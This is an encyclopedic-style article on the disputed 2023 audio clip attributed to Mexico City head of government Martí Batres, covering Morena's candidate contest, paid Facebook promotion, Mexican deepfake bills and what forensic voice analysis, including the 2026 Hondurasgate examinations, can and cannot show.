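# The Martí Batres recording of 2023: a leaked audio, a claim of AI forgery and the liar's dividend

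## The contest for the candidacy, the recording and the denial

The Martí Batres recording is an audio clip that began to circulate in Mexico around 31 October 2023. In it, a speaker who sounds like Martí Batres, then head of government of Mexico City, discusses the contest inside Morena, the country's governing party, to choose a candidate for his office. The speaker seems to promote Clara Brugada over the favourite, Omar García Harfuch. Batres said the clip was false and had been made with artificial intelligence, but no public proof has emerged either way.

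A voice clone is synthetic speech from a model that imitates a particular person's voice from samples. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass as a record of a real person, so a voice clone becomes a deepfake when someone presents it as the person's own speech. In Capital's *Va Morena por sancionar audios falsos generado por IA* (2024), Armando Corona Arvizu, a Morena deputy who proposed penalties for such recordings a year after the Batres affair, says they can fool even experts. The technology can also produce a liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gets by falsely calling genuine evidence fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

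### The contenders and the rules

The head of government (*jefe* or *jefa de Gobierno*) is Mexico City's elected chief executive, whom English-language media usually call the "mayor". Batres took over the post as a substitute in June 2023, when Claudia Sheinbaum left it to seek the presidency. He was not a contender for the 2024 election. The columnist Juan R. Hernández, in a press digest from SSC CDMX, the city's security ministry, listed him among those who had declined to take part. Hernández also ruled out García Harfuch, who later entered the race.

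Brugada was the mayor of Iztapalapa, the city's most populous borough, and had her base on the left of the party. On 7 September she announced she would take leave from 15 September to seek the candidacy. Batres met her the same day, according to the press chronology in the Centro de Estudios de la Democracia y Elecciones' *Gubernaturas* (2023), compiled at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana. Three days later President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's spokesman, Jesús Ramírez Cuevas, supported her at her last report as borough mayor.

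García Harfuch had run the city's police since 2019. In June 2020 he survived an attack in which gunmen fired more than 300 shots at his car. He polled well, but part of the left distrusted him. He had been a Federal Police coordinator in Guerrero state when 43 students from Ayotzinapa disappeared there in 2014, and a government truth commission placed him at meetings where the government of the time put together its disputed account of the crime. García Harfuch has repeatedly distanced himself from the case. He resigned as police chief on 9 September, saying he was leaving to work with Sheinbaum, by then the party's choice for president.

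The contest followed an existing division in the party. Martínez, Rangel and Vela (2023), in *García Harfuch aprovecha la base de Claudia y Brugada muestra "músculo"*, described García Harfuch as having the backing of part of Sheinbaum's organisation in the capital. Ricardo Monreal, another potential contender, dropped out on 12 September, saying that "Claudia" had already made the decision. A press report from the later election campaign, in the clippings of the city's electoral institute (IECM), named Batres and Ramírez as the leaders of a bloc hostile to Sheinbaum's. In public, Batres kept to procedure. He said in September that it was up to the party leadership to announce how it would choose, and that officials who wanted to run would have to leave their posts when the law or the party's guidelines required it. A recording of him working for one contender would have contradicted that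 stance, though it would hardly have surprised anyone who followed the party.

Morena used a poll to select its candidate. The party issued its call on 19 September, took registrations on 25 and 26 September and then drew up a shortlist. The list had four names at first, according to a press digest of 29 September from Mexico's supreme court (Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación, 2023), and the deputy Miguel Torruco was later added as a fifth. The winner would formally become a "coordinator" of committees to defend the Fourth Transformation, López Obrador's name for his political project, and would later become the candidate. Mario Delgado, the party's national president, promised that there would be no deal among the leadership.

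Because of the gender parity rule, the poll alone did not decide the candidacy. Nine state executives were up for election in 2024, counting Mexico City, and the national electoral institute required each party to nominate five women and four men, according to another of the clippings at the IECM. If men won more than four of Morena's nine polls, some of them would have to give way to women. The party would then have an obvious reason to replace men in places where the best-placed woman had finished close behind the winning man, since that would do the party the least harm.

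Brugada could therefore become the candidate without winning, provided she lost by little, or at least by less than women elsewhere. Her supporters were saying so by mid-October. In a column included in SSC CDMX's *Síntesis informativa* (2023), Luis Cárdenas of El Universal wrote that she might become the candidate on grounds of gender even if she finished behind. In the same collection, Jorge Fernández of Excélsior thought García Harfuch's lead was too wide for her to overturn. Salvador Guerrero pointed to how each would do against the opposition, a measure on which an August poll had shown them equally competitive. Anyone who wanted to influence the outcome had a motive to influence what people believed about the size of the gap.

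Pollsters disagreed about the size of García Harfuch's lead. In mid-October a Buendía & Márquez poll put him 12 points ahead of Brugada, at 39% to 27%, as Político MX's *Encuesta de El Universal* (2023) reported. The poll closest in time to the recording, a Poligrama telephone survey of 1,000 people on 31 October, had him at 42% and Brugada at 31.5%, according to La Voz del Mayab's *Omar García Harfuch lidera encuesta de Morena para candidatura por la CDMX* (2023). Hugo López-Gatell, who had led the federal response to Covid-19, had 15.2%, Torruco 6.3% and Mariana Boy, the city's environmental prosecutor, 5%.

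Poligrama gave a margin of error of 3.10 points at 95% confidence. That is the usual figure for a single share in a sample of 1,000, and the margin on the gap between two contenders is larger. For shares p₁ and p₂ in one simple random sample of n people it is

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n],

which comes to about 5.3 points here. So García Harfuch's lead of 10.5 points was real as far as sampling error goes, but the true lead could have been anywhere between roughly 5 and 16. The five shares also add up to exactly 100%, with no room for undecided respondents. If Poligrama left those people out of the calculation, the uncertainty was somewhat greater still.

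A third poll, by Lorena Becerra, found 34% for García Harfuch and 31% for Brugada among the general population, which the columnist Luisa Cantú of Opinión 51 called a technical tie. A switch to Brugada would have been easy to defend on Becerra's numbers but much harder on those of Buendía & Márquez.

### The recording

Morena was due to announce its choice on 30 October but postponed the announcement to 10 November. Capital CDMX (2023), a weekly with strong opinions about both contenders, attributed the delay to a lack of agreement within the party. The recording came out during this extension, quite possibly on its second day.

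The best evidence for the date is indirect. X, formerly Twitter, lets users add fact-checking notes to other people's posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves one from 2 November, which relays Batres's denial in response to a post whose text is not in the archive. The post's ID number, 1719587834397597702, encodes the time of posting. Dividing it by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed starting point in November 2010. The post was therefore made at 05:31 UTC on 1 November, or 23:31 on 31 October in Mexico City.

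The clip therefore probably first appeared no later than the late evening of 31 October, assuming that the post carried or discussed the recording. The content of the note makes that assumption reasonable, but the clip may have circulated earlier, on X or in private messages. Press coverage does not narrow the date much. La Voz del Mayab wrote on 4 November that the audio had leaked "a few days ago", which is consistent with this date, but named neither an account nor a platform. These sources do not identify the first uploader.

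If the clip surfaced only on the night of 31 October, Poligrama conducted most or all of that day's interviews before it came out. The poll's 10.5-point gap would then reflect the race before the scandal and could not show whether the scandal changed anyone's preference.

Published accounts quote very little of the recording. In the English version of her column, Cantú gives what she describes as the opening phrase, in which the speaker says somebody has already sent word of how Brugada "is doing in the poll and she is way down". The other accounts paraphrase the recording and differ in how serious they make the speaker's conduct sound. La Voz del Mayab reported that the speaker asks for support to go to Brugada instead of García Harfuch. *Morena va por penar hasta con ocho años uso delictivo de Inteligencia* (2023), a press article of 15 November republished by the Cámara de Diputados, the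 lower house of Congress, describes the speaker giving instructions for actions to keep García Harfuch from winning the poll. The BBC programme Trending summarised the clip as a discussion of a campaign against a candidate.

All of these accounts could describe one conversation. A speaker who has just heard that Brugada is far behind might well ask for help for her and for something to slow down her rival. Asking allies to back a contender is ordinary factional politics, but an order from a head of government to stop someone winning a party poll comes close to an abuse of office. The published fragments do not show which of the two the clip contains. The accounts also do not give the length of the recording or name the person on the other end, if there was one, who could confirm the conversation or deny that it took place.

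Cantú thought the opening phrase revealed the clip's purpose, which was to help García Harfuch by suggesting that Brugada was too far behind for the parity rule to help her. She also described the clip as an AI creation, in a column mainly about paid promotion on García Harfuch's behalf. Her account of whom the clip favoured is persuasive, because it harms Brugada to have her most powerful supposed ally concede that she is losing badly, and it embarrasses the ally as well. But Cantú cites no test of the audio, and the clip's effect does not show that it was forged. A genuine conversation would have done the same damage and given García Harfuch's supporters the same reason to spread it.

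The content of the recording is no better guide to whether it is genuine. "Way down" fits a 12-point deficit well and Becerra's 3 points poorly, but a politician might have been looking at private figures, and a forger could have read the newspapers. Batres's place in the anti-Sheinbaum bloc makes it plausible that he said this, but it would also have made him the obvious person to imitate.

### The denial and the reactions

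Batres reportedly said "es falso, está producido con inteligencia artificial" ("it is false, it is produced with artificial intelligence"). The note on X quotes these words from a report by the news site Político MX and adds, in paraphrase, that he condemned the attempt to attribute to him things he never said about Morena's process. The note dates from 07:46 Mexico City time on 2 November, so he had made the denial by then, within about 32 hours of the post it answers. The note does not give the place or occasion of the denial.

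In the statement, Batres claimed both that the recording was false and that it had been made with AI. He was in a position to know whether he had said the words, but he may have been guessing about the method, since an impersonator or an editor splicing together real speech could also have produced a false recording. If the recording was genuine, both claims were untrue.

AI forgery was at least a credible explanation for the recording by then. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audios Fuel Election Uncertainty in Mexico* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gathers press coverage from the end of November about cloned voices of Mexican candidates, which experts found hard to detect or verify. The entry does not mention Batres, and other fakes are not evidence enough that this recording was fake.

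The accounts of the denial in La Voz del Mayab and in the article of 15 November mention no original file, expert report or legal complaint from Batres, but they are brief, and he may have done more than they record. If he never had the conversation, he had no original recording to hand over. He could still have commissioned an independent analysis, or accounted for his whereabouts and calls if the clip could be tied to a particular day.

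Even the X user who passed on the denial in a note did not tick the form's box for manipulated media, though they ticked those for outdated information and missing context. The omission may have been careless. Four other users rated the note, too few for X to give it a verdict.

The clearest reaction from inside the party came from Torruco, who had also been a contender. In mid-November he proposed a prison term of two to eight years for criminal uses of AI and cited the Batres audio as an example. Relying on Batres's account, he described a "presumed" manoeuvre to simulate Batres's voice and said that the situation "must be clarified". He then called for establishing who might have created the audio to harm the head of government, which assumes that it was fabricated. Two weeks after the leak, Torruco, a Morena legislator, was inclined to believe Batres but still regarded the audio's authenticity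 as an open question.

None of these accounts reports a comment on the recording from Brugada or García Harfuch. Brugada had commented on an earlier dispute, over a video of people painting over García Harfuch's advertising to put up messages for her. According to a news summary from SSC CDMX, she disowned the act and asked her supporters to back her in the poll instead. Proceso (2023) reported that when the results came in on 11 November, she said she was committed to them and he said he was honoured by his level of acceptance. García Harfuch had won the poll, but the candidacy would go to Brugada.

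Both may have had reasons to leave the clip alone. In October the columnist Alejo Sánchez wrote in El Financiero about a pact under which the loser would accept the result and campaign for the winner. In early November the party leadership promised legislative seats to those who lost the polls, according to a column in SSC CDMX's digest for 3 November. A public fight over the recording would have put such arrangements at risk, but whether this influenced either of them is conjecture. These accounts also contain no statement from the party leadership on the clip.

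The dispute was still unresolved after the contest, when the BBC World Service broadcast Jack Goodman and Laura García's *The Mexican mayor and a deepfake scandal* (2024) on 27 January 2024. Batres had claimed that the audio was AI-generated, while others were convinced it was real.

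## How the recording spread and what followed

People who thought the recording was a forgery could cite Batres's word and an apparent paid campaign to spread it through Facebook pages that favoured García Harfuch. The figures for the paid promotion are large but poorly supported, and even if they are right, they are weaker evidence of forgery than they seem.

### Paid pages on Facebook

Anyone who runs a Facebook page can pay Meta, Facebook's owner, to show its posts to people who do not follow it. A political operator can give a page the name and look of a news outlet, post flattering stories about one contender or damaging ones about another, and pay to promote them. Readers may take the posts for journalism, and the contender who benefits can deny any connection.

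The method had been used in Mexico before. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook assets supported Mexican governor’s successful election campaign* (2021) describes four pages that campaigned for Ricardo Gallardo Cardona, who won his election. The pages linked to different websites that appeared independent, but a single organisation, Agenda Política, had registered all the sites on the same day.

Both leading contenders in the Mexico City contest had help of this kind. Animal Político's *Harfuch gasta 1.6 mdp en Facebook, en solo dos semanas* (2023) counted 19 pages that had spent 1.6 million pesos on advertisements promoting García Harfuch and 15 that had spent 213,660 pesos promoting Brugada. The spending ran from July to 27 September, not just the two weeks in the headline. All the pages promoting Brugada posed as news media. Neither contender acknowledged the advertising as their own.

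A later count by Animal Político, which Cantú cites, found thirteen pages that had spent more than 2.4 million pesos on García Harfuch in a month and a half. Many of them copied the visual branding of real outlets, and they made montages that attributed false stories to other sources.

Eleven of the 19 pages that promoted García Harfuch in the first count also promoted other politicians, including the governor of Quintana Roo and a man who hoped to govern Guanajuato. One page had bought advertisements in 2020 and 2021 under the names of a news agency in Guerrero and a deputy from another party. It looks as if contractors were selling the same pages to several clients, though Animal Político did not establish who ran the pages.

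### Escorcia's figures

Cantú wrote in her column that Alberto Escorcia, a researcher, had found that somebody spent at least 32 million pesos on making the audio go viral. She also quoted his answer when the outlet N360 asked who was behind it. He described a network of 700 pages that promoted García Harfuch and attacked Brugada. He said it had run 13,000 advertisements since June for 38 million pesos, including 4 million for attacks on other politicians.

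| Count | Pages | Period in 2023 | Pesos spent | Average per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Político, for Brugada | 15 | July to 27 September | 213,660 | 14,000 |
| Animal Político, for García Harfuch | 19 | July to 27 September | 1.6 million | 84,000 |
| Animal Político's later count, in Cantú | 13 | a month and a half | over 2.4 million | 185,000 |
| Escorcia on the whole network, in Cantú | 700 | June to the time of the interview | 38 million | 54,000 |
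| Escorcia on the audio alone, in Cantú | not given | about eleven days at most | at least 32 million | not known |

The network's average spending per page is not unusual compared with Animal Político's counts, but the total of 32 million pesos is much harder to believe. The recording surfaced around 31 October, and Cantú was writing before Morena announced its choice in the early hours of 11 November, so spending would have had to average about 2.9 million pesos a day. The thirteen pages in Animal Político's later count spent less than that in six weeks.

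Escorcia's own figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 32 million is part of the 38 million, only 6 million is left for everything else the network had done since June. Subtracting the 4 million for attacks leaves 2 million for promoting García Harfuch, less than Animal Político found on thirteen pages alone. If the audio counts as an attack, it cost eight times the whole budget for attacks. The 32 million could also be separate from the 38 million, but then the network Escorcia named when asked about the audio did not pay to spread it.

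Perhaps the 32 million was the total that the pages carrying the audio had spent on all their advertising over several months, and that detail was lost between the interview and the column. It would then be a narrower or earlier version of the 38 million. This guess could be checked against the original interviews, but searches have found neither of the two that Cantú names, one with Enrique Hernández and the other with N360. In her column, she does not list the pages or explain how Escorcia did his counting. Until one of these appears, the figures support the claim that somebody advertised the recording, but not any particular sum.

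Escorcia's two answers also differ on who was fighting whom. He described a one-sided network to N360, but he told Hernández about "a kind of internal war in Morena", with pages that supported the party but attacked "one or the other candidate". The second answer is closer to what Animal Político found.

### From promotion to forgery

If Escorcia was right about the network and its pages did push the recording on a large scale, whoever paid for this presumably expected it to help García Harfuch or to hurt Brugada and Batres. That would not show that they forged the recording. A genuine one would have been just as useful to them, and perhaps more so, since it would survive an expert's examination.

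Some of the pages ran invented stories under other outlets' logos, and people who do that might well be willing to fake a voice. A clip that first appeared on such a page would deserve more suspicion than one a reporter got from somebody who was in the room. But nobody has shown that this clip first appeared on those pages, or that they were among the pages that promoted it. If the operators were contractors, their past conduct would also be little evidence of where a client got the file.

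The timing of the ads would be better evidence of the clip's origin than the amount spent on them. Animal Político took its counts from Meta's public ad library. If the library showed that a page had paid to promote the clip before anyone else posted it, the page's operators would be the obvious people to ask where it came from. Even then, the clip could be a secret recording of a real conversation that someone had given them.

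### The note on X

The attempted fact-check on X did not settle the matter either. The user who wrote the note of 2 November classed the post as misinformed or potentially misleading and ticked the box for trustworthy sources. The only source in the record that Birdwatch Archive preserves is Político MX's report of Batres's denial. A reader of the note would usefully have learned that Batres rejected the recording, but the user also relied on his disputed denial to call the post misleading.

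Few people probably read the note. X shows a note to all users only after enough raters, including people who usually disagree with one another, have found it helpful. This one received its first rating within ten minutes, a second the same day, a third on 5 November and its last on 25 November, two weeks after the contest had ended. The archive still lists its status as "needs more ratings", with no sign that the status ever changed.

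### The poll and the candidacy

Morena presented its results on the night of 10 November. García Harfuch had 40.5% in the party's own poll and Brugada 26.7%, a gap of 13.8 points (Pantoja, 2023, *Esto dijeron García Harfuch y Clara Brugada al conocer las encuestas*). The party had also commissioned two "mirror" polls as a check, one from Parametría, which put the gap at 11.5 points, and one from Target, which put it at 15.

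Brugada became the candidate a few hours later. According to Mexico News Daily's *A deeper look*, women had led the polls in only two of the nine states, Veracruz and Morelos, so Morena had to replace winning men with women in three others to reach the required five. The electoral tribunal had upheld that requirement days before. García Harfuch accepted the decision in a post on X and wished Brugada success. Mexico News Daily describes a place in the Senate as the consolation prize for men replaced in this way.

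A Mitofsky poll published on 5 November suggested the party could win with Brugada instead of García Harfuch. She beat potential opposition candidates with 46% of the vote, while he beat them with 54% to 56%. However, in a November survey for El Financiero's *Elecciones 2024 en CDMX* (2024), 51% of respondents thought it unfair that García Harfuch was not the candidate, and 35% thought it fair.

These polls are too imprecise to show an effect of the size one might expect from a single audio clip. García Harfuch's lead was 12 points in the Buendía & Márquez poll that Político MX reported in mid-October and 13.8 in the party's poll, a difference of a little under 2 points. If each pollster had interviewed 1,000 people, sampling error alone could move that difference by about 7 points in either direction. Results also varied between pollsters. Becerra had the lead at 3 points, and a Mitofsky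 poll among the clippings at the IECM had it at 11.1 on one measure and 13.8 on another.

Morena's interviewers may also have finished some or all of their work before the clip spread. The party had originally planned to announce its choice on 30 October, and the clip is not known to have circulated until after that date. Other events in those weeks could also have affected opinion, including both sides' advertising and a rally on 9 November at which their supporters shouted each other down. To isolate the effect of the recording, a pollster would have needed to compare similar people who had and had not heard it.

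Brugada's selection is no better as a measure of whether people believed the clip. Cantú read the clip as an attempt to persuade people that Brugada was too far behind for the parity rule to help her. If so, it failed, since the rule helped her despite a gap of almost 14 points. That could be because people did not believe it, or because the party chose her for other reasons even though they did. The leadership already had the poll results and did not need a leaked conversation to know who was ahead.

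### The Torruco bill and Mexican law

Miguel Torruco cited the recording as one of two examples in support of his bill in Congress on criminal uses of AI. The other, according to La Razón's *Morena va por penar hasta con ocho años uso delictivo* (2023), was the case of students at the Instituto Politécnico Nacional, a public university, whose photographs someone had altered to make them appear naked.

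The Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 5793* (2024) describes the proposal, which would have added two articles to the Federal Penal Code. The offence closest to the Batres case covers anyone who modifies videos, audio, faces, voice recordings "and/or fictitious scenarios" with the intention of passing them off as real, to the detriment of someone's personal and professional activities. The penalty is two to eight years in prison and a fine of 100 to 800 days' income, and it rises by a fifth if the victim is a minor, disabled or vulnerable. The same penalty applies to anyone who uses AI to damage a person's public image or reputation, to commit fraud, or to forge official documents in order to cause another person financial loss. Another offence covers intimate sexual material.

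The bill's definition of AI includes statistical methods, search and optimisation, so it might cover much ordinary editing software. Its wording is otherwise narrow. A voice clone generated from scratch does not obviously "modify" a recording, although a prosecutor could use the clause on reputation. Only the offence on sexual material expressly mentions distribution, so page operators who paid to spread a fake political recording made by someone else might escape liability, unless a court held that they too had used AI to damage a reputation.

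None of these offences covers a false claim of forgery, because a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake has not altered or generated anything. Under a law like Torruco's, the maker of the Batres recording could have faced prison if it was forged, but the law would not have applied to the denial if the recording was genuine.

The bill went to the Justice Committee. Milenio's *Hasta 8 años de cárcel por deepfakes creados con Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) also reported that it was awaiting analysis and an opinion there. There is no sign that it ever came to a vote. Corona Arvizu's December 2024 bill, reported by Capital, dealt more directly with fake audio and expressly covered its distribution, but it too applied to people who make or spread fakes, not to those who wrongly claim that something is fake. Figueroa's *Deepkakes y boots apuntan a campañas* (2026) found that,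 by July 2026, 67 of the 85 AI bills filed in Congress since 2023 were frozen, including at least five on election campaigns. Most of those that passed were non-binding appeals to use AI well.

The rules in force by September 2026 dealt mainly with other harms. In Sinaloa, using AI to manipulate intimate sexual content without consent carries three to six years in prison, under a law the Supreme Court upheld in February 2025 (El Reportero de la Comunidad, 2025). State congresses had approved 39 of roughly 200 proposals on AI by August 2026 (El Imparcial, *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México*, 2026), and in September the national electoral institute banned deepfakes that simulate minors in political material (Vanguardia, *INE endurece reglas para el uso de IA y prohíbe deepfakes*, 2026). The main federal measures were still proposals. The Chamber of Deputies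 had unanimously approved penalties for AI-made sexual content (El Cronista), but Senate committees were still reviewing them in September (Mendez, *Mexican Senate Weighs Criminalizing Unauthorized AI-Generated Intimate Images*). A separate bill for a general AI law would also address electoral manipulation (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses*). Morena's deputies had proposed a constitutional amendment to let Congress legislate on AI for the whole country (Riviera Maya News, *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*), and rules on AI in politics were to follow once it passed (La República, *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026).

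## What voice analysis can show about the recording

No known test has settled whether the Batres recording is genuine. Public debate has centred on whether it is an embarrassing leak or an AI fake, but an examiner would have to consider at least four possibilities.

| The recording is | Evidence that would support this | How that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| genuine and unedited | the original file on a known device, continuous sound, a witness to the conversation | a forger can play a fake aloud and record it on a phone in one take |
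| genuine but edited | jumps in background noise or breathing, a longer version with the missing words | apps and phone lines also cause dropouts |
| a voice clone | high scores from several detectors, the forger's working files | compression can make real speech look synthetic |
| a human impersonator | steady differences from Batres in vowels, rhythm or habits of speech | people sound different when they are tired, ill or on the phone |

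These can overlap, for example if someone spliced a cloned sentence into a real conversation.

Simple editing has received too little attention in this case. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections*, found that many of the supposed AI deepfakes of that election cycle were made with ordinary editing tools. An expert quoted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) pointed out that audio can be faked in many ways without deepfake technology. An editor who removed the words "they say that" could make a rumour Batres was repeating sound like his own opinion, and every remaining word would be in his real voice.

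### Known tests of the clip

In the only known test of the recording, Jack Goodman and Laura García ran AI detection tools on it for their 19-minute BBC programme in January 2024. The BBC World Service uses the word "deepfake" in the programme's title, but in its published summaries it gives no verdict or scores and does not name the tools or any experts. Anyone who wants to assess the results has to get them from the broadcast.

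Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo later wrote that experts had raised doubts about Batres's claim of AI forgery. They interviewed or hosted 13 specialists in elections, AI, journalism and related fields, but they do not name the experts who had doubts or describe a test. They link to an Animal Político explainer on the clip but report no test result from it. The experts may have doubted the claim only because Batres had an incentive to deny a genuine recording. Oddly, Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo still list the case among the five most widely covered malicious uses of generative AI in the election.

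Cantú and others who called the clip AI-made do not seem to have tested it either. Journalists had few good tools at the time. Prisa Media launched VerificAudio, a detector for Spanish-language audio, on 12 March 2024, more than four months after the clip surfaced and about six weeks after the BBC programme (Nieman Lab, 2024). DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, tried three free detectors (Hiya, DeepfakeTotal and DeepFake-O-Meter) and wrote that journalists still lacked a dependable one. In 2025 International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, wrote that no method could yet detect AI-generated content quickly and accurately enough to prevent the worst harm.

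An expert examination need not take long. In May 2022 a damaging 28-second clip of Alejandro Moreno, leader of the Mexican opposition party PRI, appeared on a Facebook page in the name of the governor of Campeche. According to Latinus (2022), Moreno asked for an examination the next day, and two days later an engineer declared the clip not authentic. A finding that a party commissions from its own expert, based on a copy from Facebook, is unlikely to convince its opponents, but other experts can check it.

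### How an examination proceeds

An examiner would first ask for the original file and the device that recorded it. Social networks and messaging apps usually re-encode audio, which discards detail and often removes the date and device information. The examiner then computes the received file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can show that nobody altered the file in the laboratory, but not whether anyone altered it earlier. No original of the Batres recording has surfaced in public. The best substitute would be the earliest surviving upload, since later copies have probably lost more detail.

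The examiner then looks for cuts by listening closely and studying a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An edit may leave a click, a breath that stops halfway or a sudden change in the room noise. These signs can distinguish an edited conversation from a continuous one, but they are much less useful for detecting a cloned voice, because a forger can generate a whole speech without any cuts.

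An examiner would need recordings known to be of Batres to compare with the leaked audio. A head of government leaves hours of recordings, but most are speeches and press conferences, and people talk differently in private. Voice-comparison software turns each recording into a list of numbers that describe the voice and measures how different the lists are. A clear mismatch would point towards an impersonator, while a match would count against an impersonator but not against a clone, because cloning software is designed to reproduce a particular person's voice.

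A synthetic speech detector is meant to catch the clone. It is usually a neural network that has learned from many labelled examples of real and generated speech, and it gives a new recording a score according to which group it resembles. Much depends on whether the new recording is like the examples:

- Compression discards details that listeners barely notice, and some of the traces left by a speech generator may be among them. It also adds distortions of its own, which a detector can mistake for signs of synthesis. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs the detection company AI or Not, told Michigan Public (2024) that phone calls, YouTube videos and TikTok videos each leave a different kind of trace, and that the company's public model is less accurate than the ones it trains for particular clients.
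- Background noise can cover the same traces. Forgers may add noise or a telephone effect for this reason, but genuine secret recordings tend to sound bad too.
- A short clip gives the detector less to average over. One forensic program scores speech in half-second steps, so a 28-second clip yields only 56 scores, and neighbouring scores are not independent.
- Spanish is a problem if the training examples were mostly English. The detector may then treat an unfamiliar rhythm or accent as a sign of synthesis, or miss a flaw that any Mexican listener would hear. Good results on Spanish from Madrid would not guarantee good results on Spanish from Mexico City.

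Detectors also go out of date unless their makers keep adding examples from new speech generators, which were appearing all the time in late 2023.

The recording's provenance can settle whether it is authentic, which analysis of the sound cannot do. An examiner would want to know who made the recording, on what device, and how it reached the internet. The phone and original file from the other person in the conversation, or a forger's project folder, would be stronger evidence than any detector score.

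### What a detector's result is worth

A detector that catches most clones is of little use if it also flags a lot of genuine speech. The following example is illustrative, and its error rates do not come from any real product. Suppose a detector flags 65% of clones and 35% of genuine clips. A flag is then 65/35, or about 1.86, times as probable if the clip is a clone as it is if the clip is genuine. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

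odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Someone who thought the recording was equally likely to be cloned or genuine would start at odds of 1 to 1. If the detector flagged the clip, the odds of a clone would rise to 1.86 to 1, or a probability of 65%. Someone who started at 20%, or 1 to 4, would end at about 32% and should still think the clip is probably genuine. If the detector did not flag the clip, the ratio would be 35/65, and the person who started at 50% would drop to 35%.

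A second detector with the same error rates adds less evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Two flags would raise a 50% prior to about 78% if the detectors' errors were independent. But detectors often learn from similar collections of speech, and a badly compressed file may cause both to make the same mistake. If their errors always coincided, the second flag would add nothing.

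The result is even weaker when editing and impersonation are considered again. Suppose all four explanations start at 25%, and the detector flags 35% of edited speech and impersonations, the same rate as for ordinary human speech. A flag raises the probability of a clone from 25% to 38%. Without a flag, the probability of a clone falls to 15%, but the probability that the clip is misleading, whether through cloning, editing or impersonation, only falls from 75% to 72%. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that Batres said what he seems to say in the clip.

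Better error rates would change this. If a detector that flagged 95% of clones and 5% of genuine clips flagged this recording, even the 20% prior probability of a clone would rise to 83%. But the detector's maker may have measured such rates on clean speech, and they may not hold for a compressed leak.

### The Honduran recordings of 2026

A more recent leak shows what full examinations can find and how much they can disagree. In 2026 the Spanish outlet Diario Red and a group of Honduran journalists published 37 audio files under the name Hondurasgate. In them, voices like those of former president Juan Orlando Hernández, President Nasry Asfura and others seem to plan a campaign against left-wing governments in Latin America. Hernández denied that the voice was his.

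Miguel Ángel de la Torre Guijarro, who runs the Madrid audio laboratory Graudio Forensics, examined two of the files for a client, Beatriz Parra Cruz (*Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio*, 2026). He does not state her connection to the affair. He received two YouTube links on 6 May, downloaded the sound as MP3 files through a conversion website and signed his report on 18 May.

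One file sounds like a voice message with only one man speaking. De la Torre found 64 points where the signal cut out completely, 15 other sounds he did not think normal speech would produce, and breathing he considered incompatible with a continuous natural recording. He concluded that someone had deliberately edited the file, and he put the probability of synthetic speech at 76%.

The 64 cuts are weaker evidence than they sound. The latest moment he cites in this file is just under 1:34, so if the clip ends about there, the signal drops out roughly every second and a half. The two gaps he gives exact times for last 0.07 and 0.01 seconds. It is hard to see why anyone would edit a speech by hand that often. Noise-reduction software that mutes the microphone between words could leave the same pattern, but so could a forger stitching together short pieces of synthetic speech, and the number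 of cuts alone is not enough to determine which happened. The breathing is more interesting evidence, but it depends on his judgement of what natural breathing looks like after YouTube and a converter have both processed it.

The other file sounds like a phone call between two men. De la Torre found no cuts, but he noted six odd sounds, a lack of hesitation or changes of pace, and missing frequencies around 4 and 12 kilohertz. He put the probability of synthetic speech at 72%. The missing frequencies are weak evidence on their own, because traditional phone lines carry almost nothing above 3.4 kilohertz.

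The detector's 72% can be read as the chance that the call is fake only by someone who thought real and fake equally likely beforehand, and only if the detector's percentages are well calibrated. Under those assumptions, the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 72/28, or about 2.6. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the call was fake would end at 39%. De la Torre gives no false positive rate for the detector. He includes its output for the phone call but not for the voice message, so readers cannot check the 76% for the message. He warns that no examination could be conclusive without the original files and the recording device.

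Other examiners reached a different result on the phone call. Criterio.hn's *Hondurasgate* (2026) reports findings by two teams, Deep Media and Cauth AI, on three of the leaked files. One file has the same title as the phone call De la Torre examined. Deep Media judged it probably real, with a single suspicious spike at 1:56, and every detector Cauth AI used classified it as real. De la Torre had not found signs of spontaneous speech in the call, but Cauth AI reported natural voice and intonation. However, Cauth AI's team had not listened to the file and relied entirely on automatic reports.

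The examiners may have disagreed partly because they used different copies. De la Torre had an MP3 made from a YouTube video. Cauth AI had files in Opus, a format common in messaging apps, which were probably closer to the originals. File handling also affected the second examination. Deep Media first joined the three recordings into one MP3 and reported signs of manipulation in all of them, but it revised its conclusion about the phone call after analysing each recording separately.

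The voice message with the 64 cuts was not among the three files, so neither team contradicted or confirmed De la Torre's 76%. Both suspected manipulation in one of the other two recordings, where Cauth AI found the silences about 250 times quieter than in the phone call. On the last recording, Deep Media saw little evidence of AI, while Cauth AI thought it might be synthetic, partly because the pitch was so regular. *When Voices Lie*, by Fernández and Flores Báez, instead treats erratic pitch as a hallmark of synthetic or manipulated speech. Different generators may well produce different faults, but an examiner who can count either regular or erratic pitch against a recording will find something wrong with many real voices.

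The nonprofit Earshot also examined three files, two of Hernández and one of Asfura, for Drop Site News' *Hondurasgate*. It listened for breaths, hesitations, room noise and microphone distortion, and used a program called Resemblyzer to compare the voices with known recordings. Earshot concluded that the files were authentic and probably not AI-generated, but with only moderate confidence because of their telephone quality. It is not clear whether De la Torre examined any of the same files. The publishers had run their own check with software from the company Phonexia and said that it ruled out AI. Phonexia then distanced itself from the verification, and the publishers told Drop Site News that they had used a standard commercial licence and had no formal partnership with the company.

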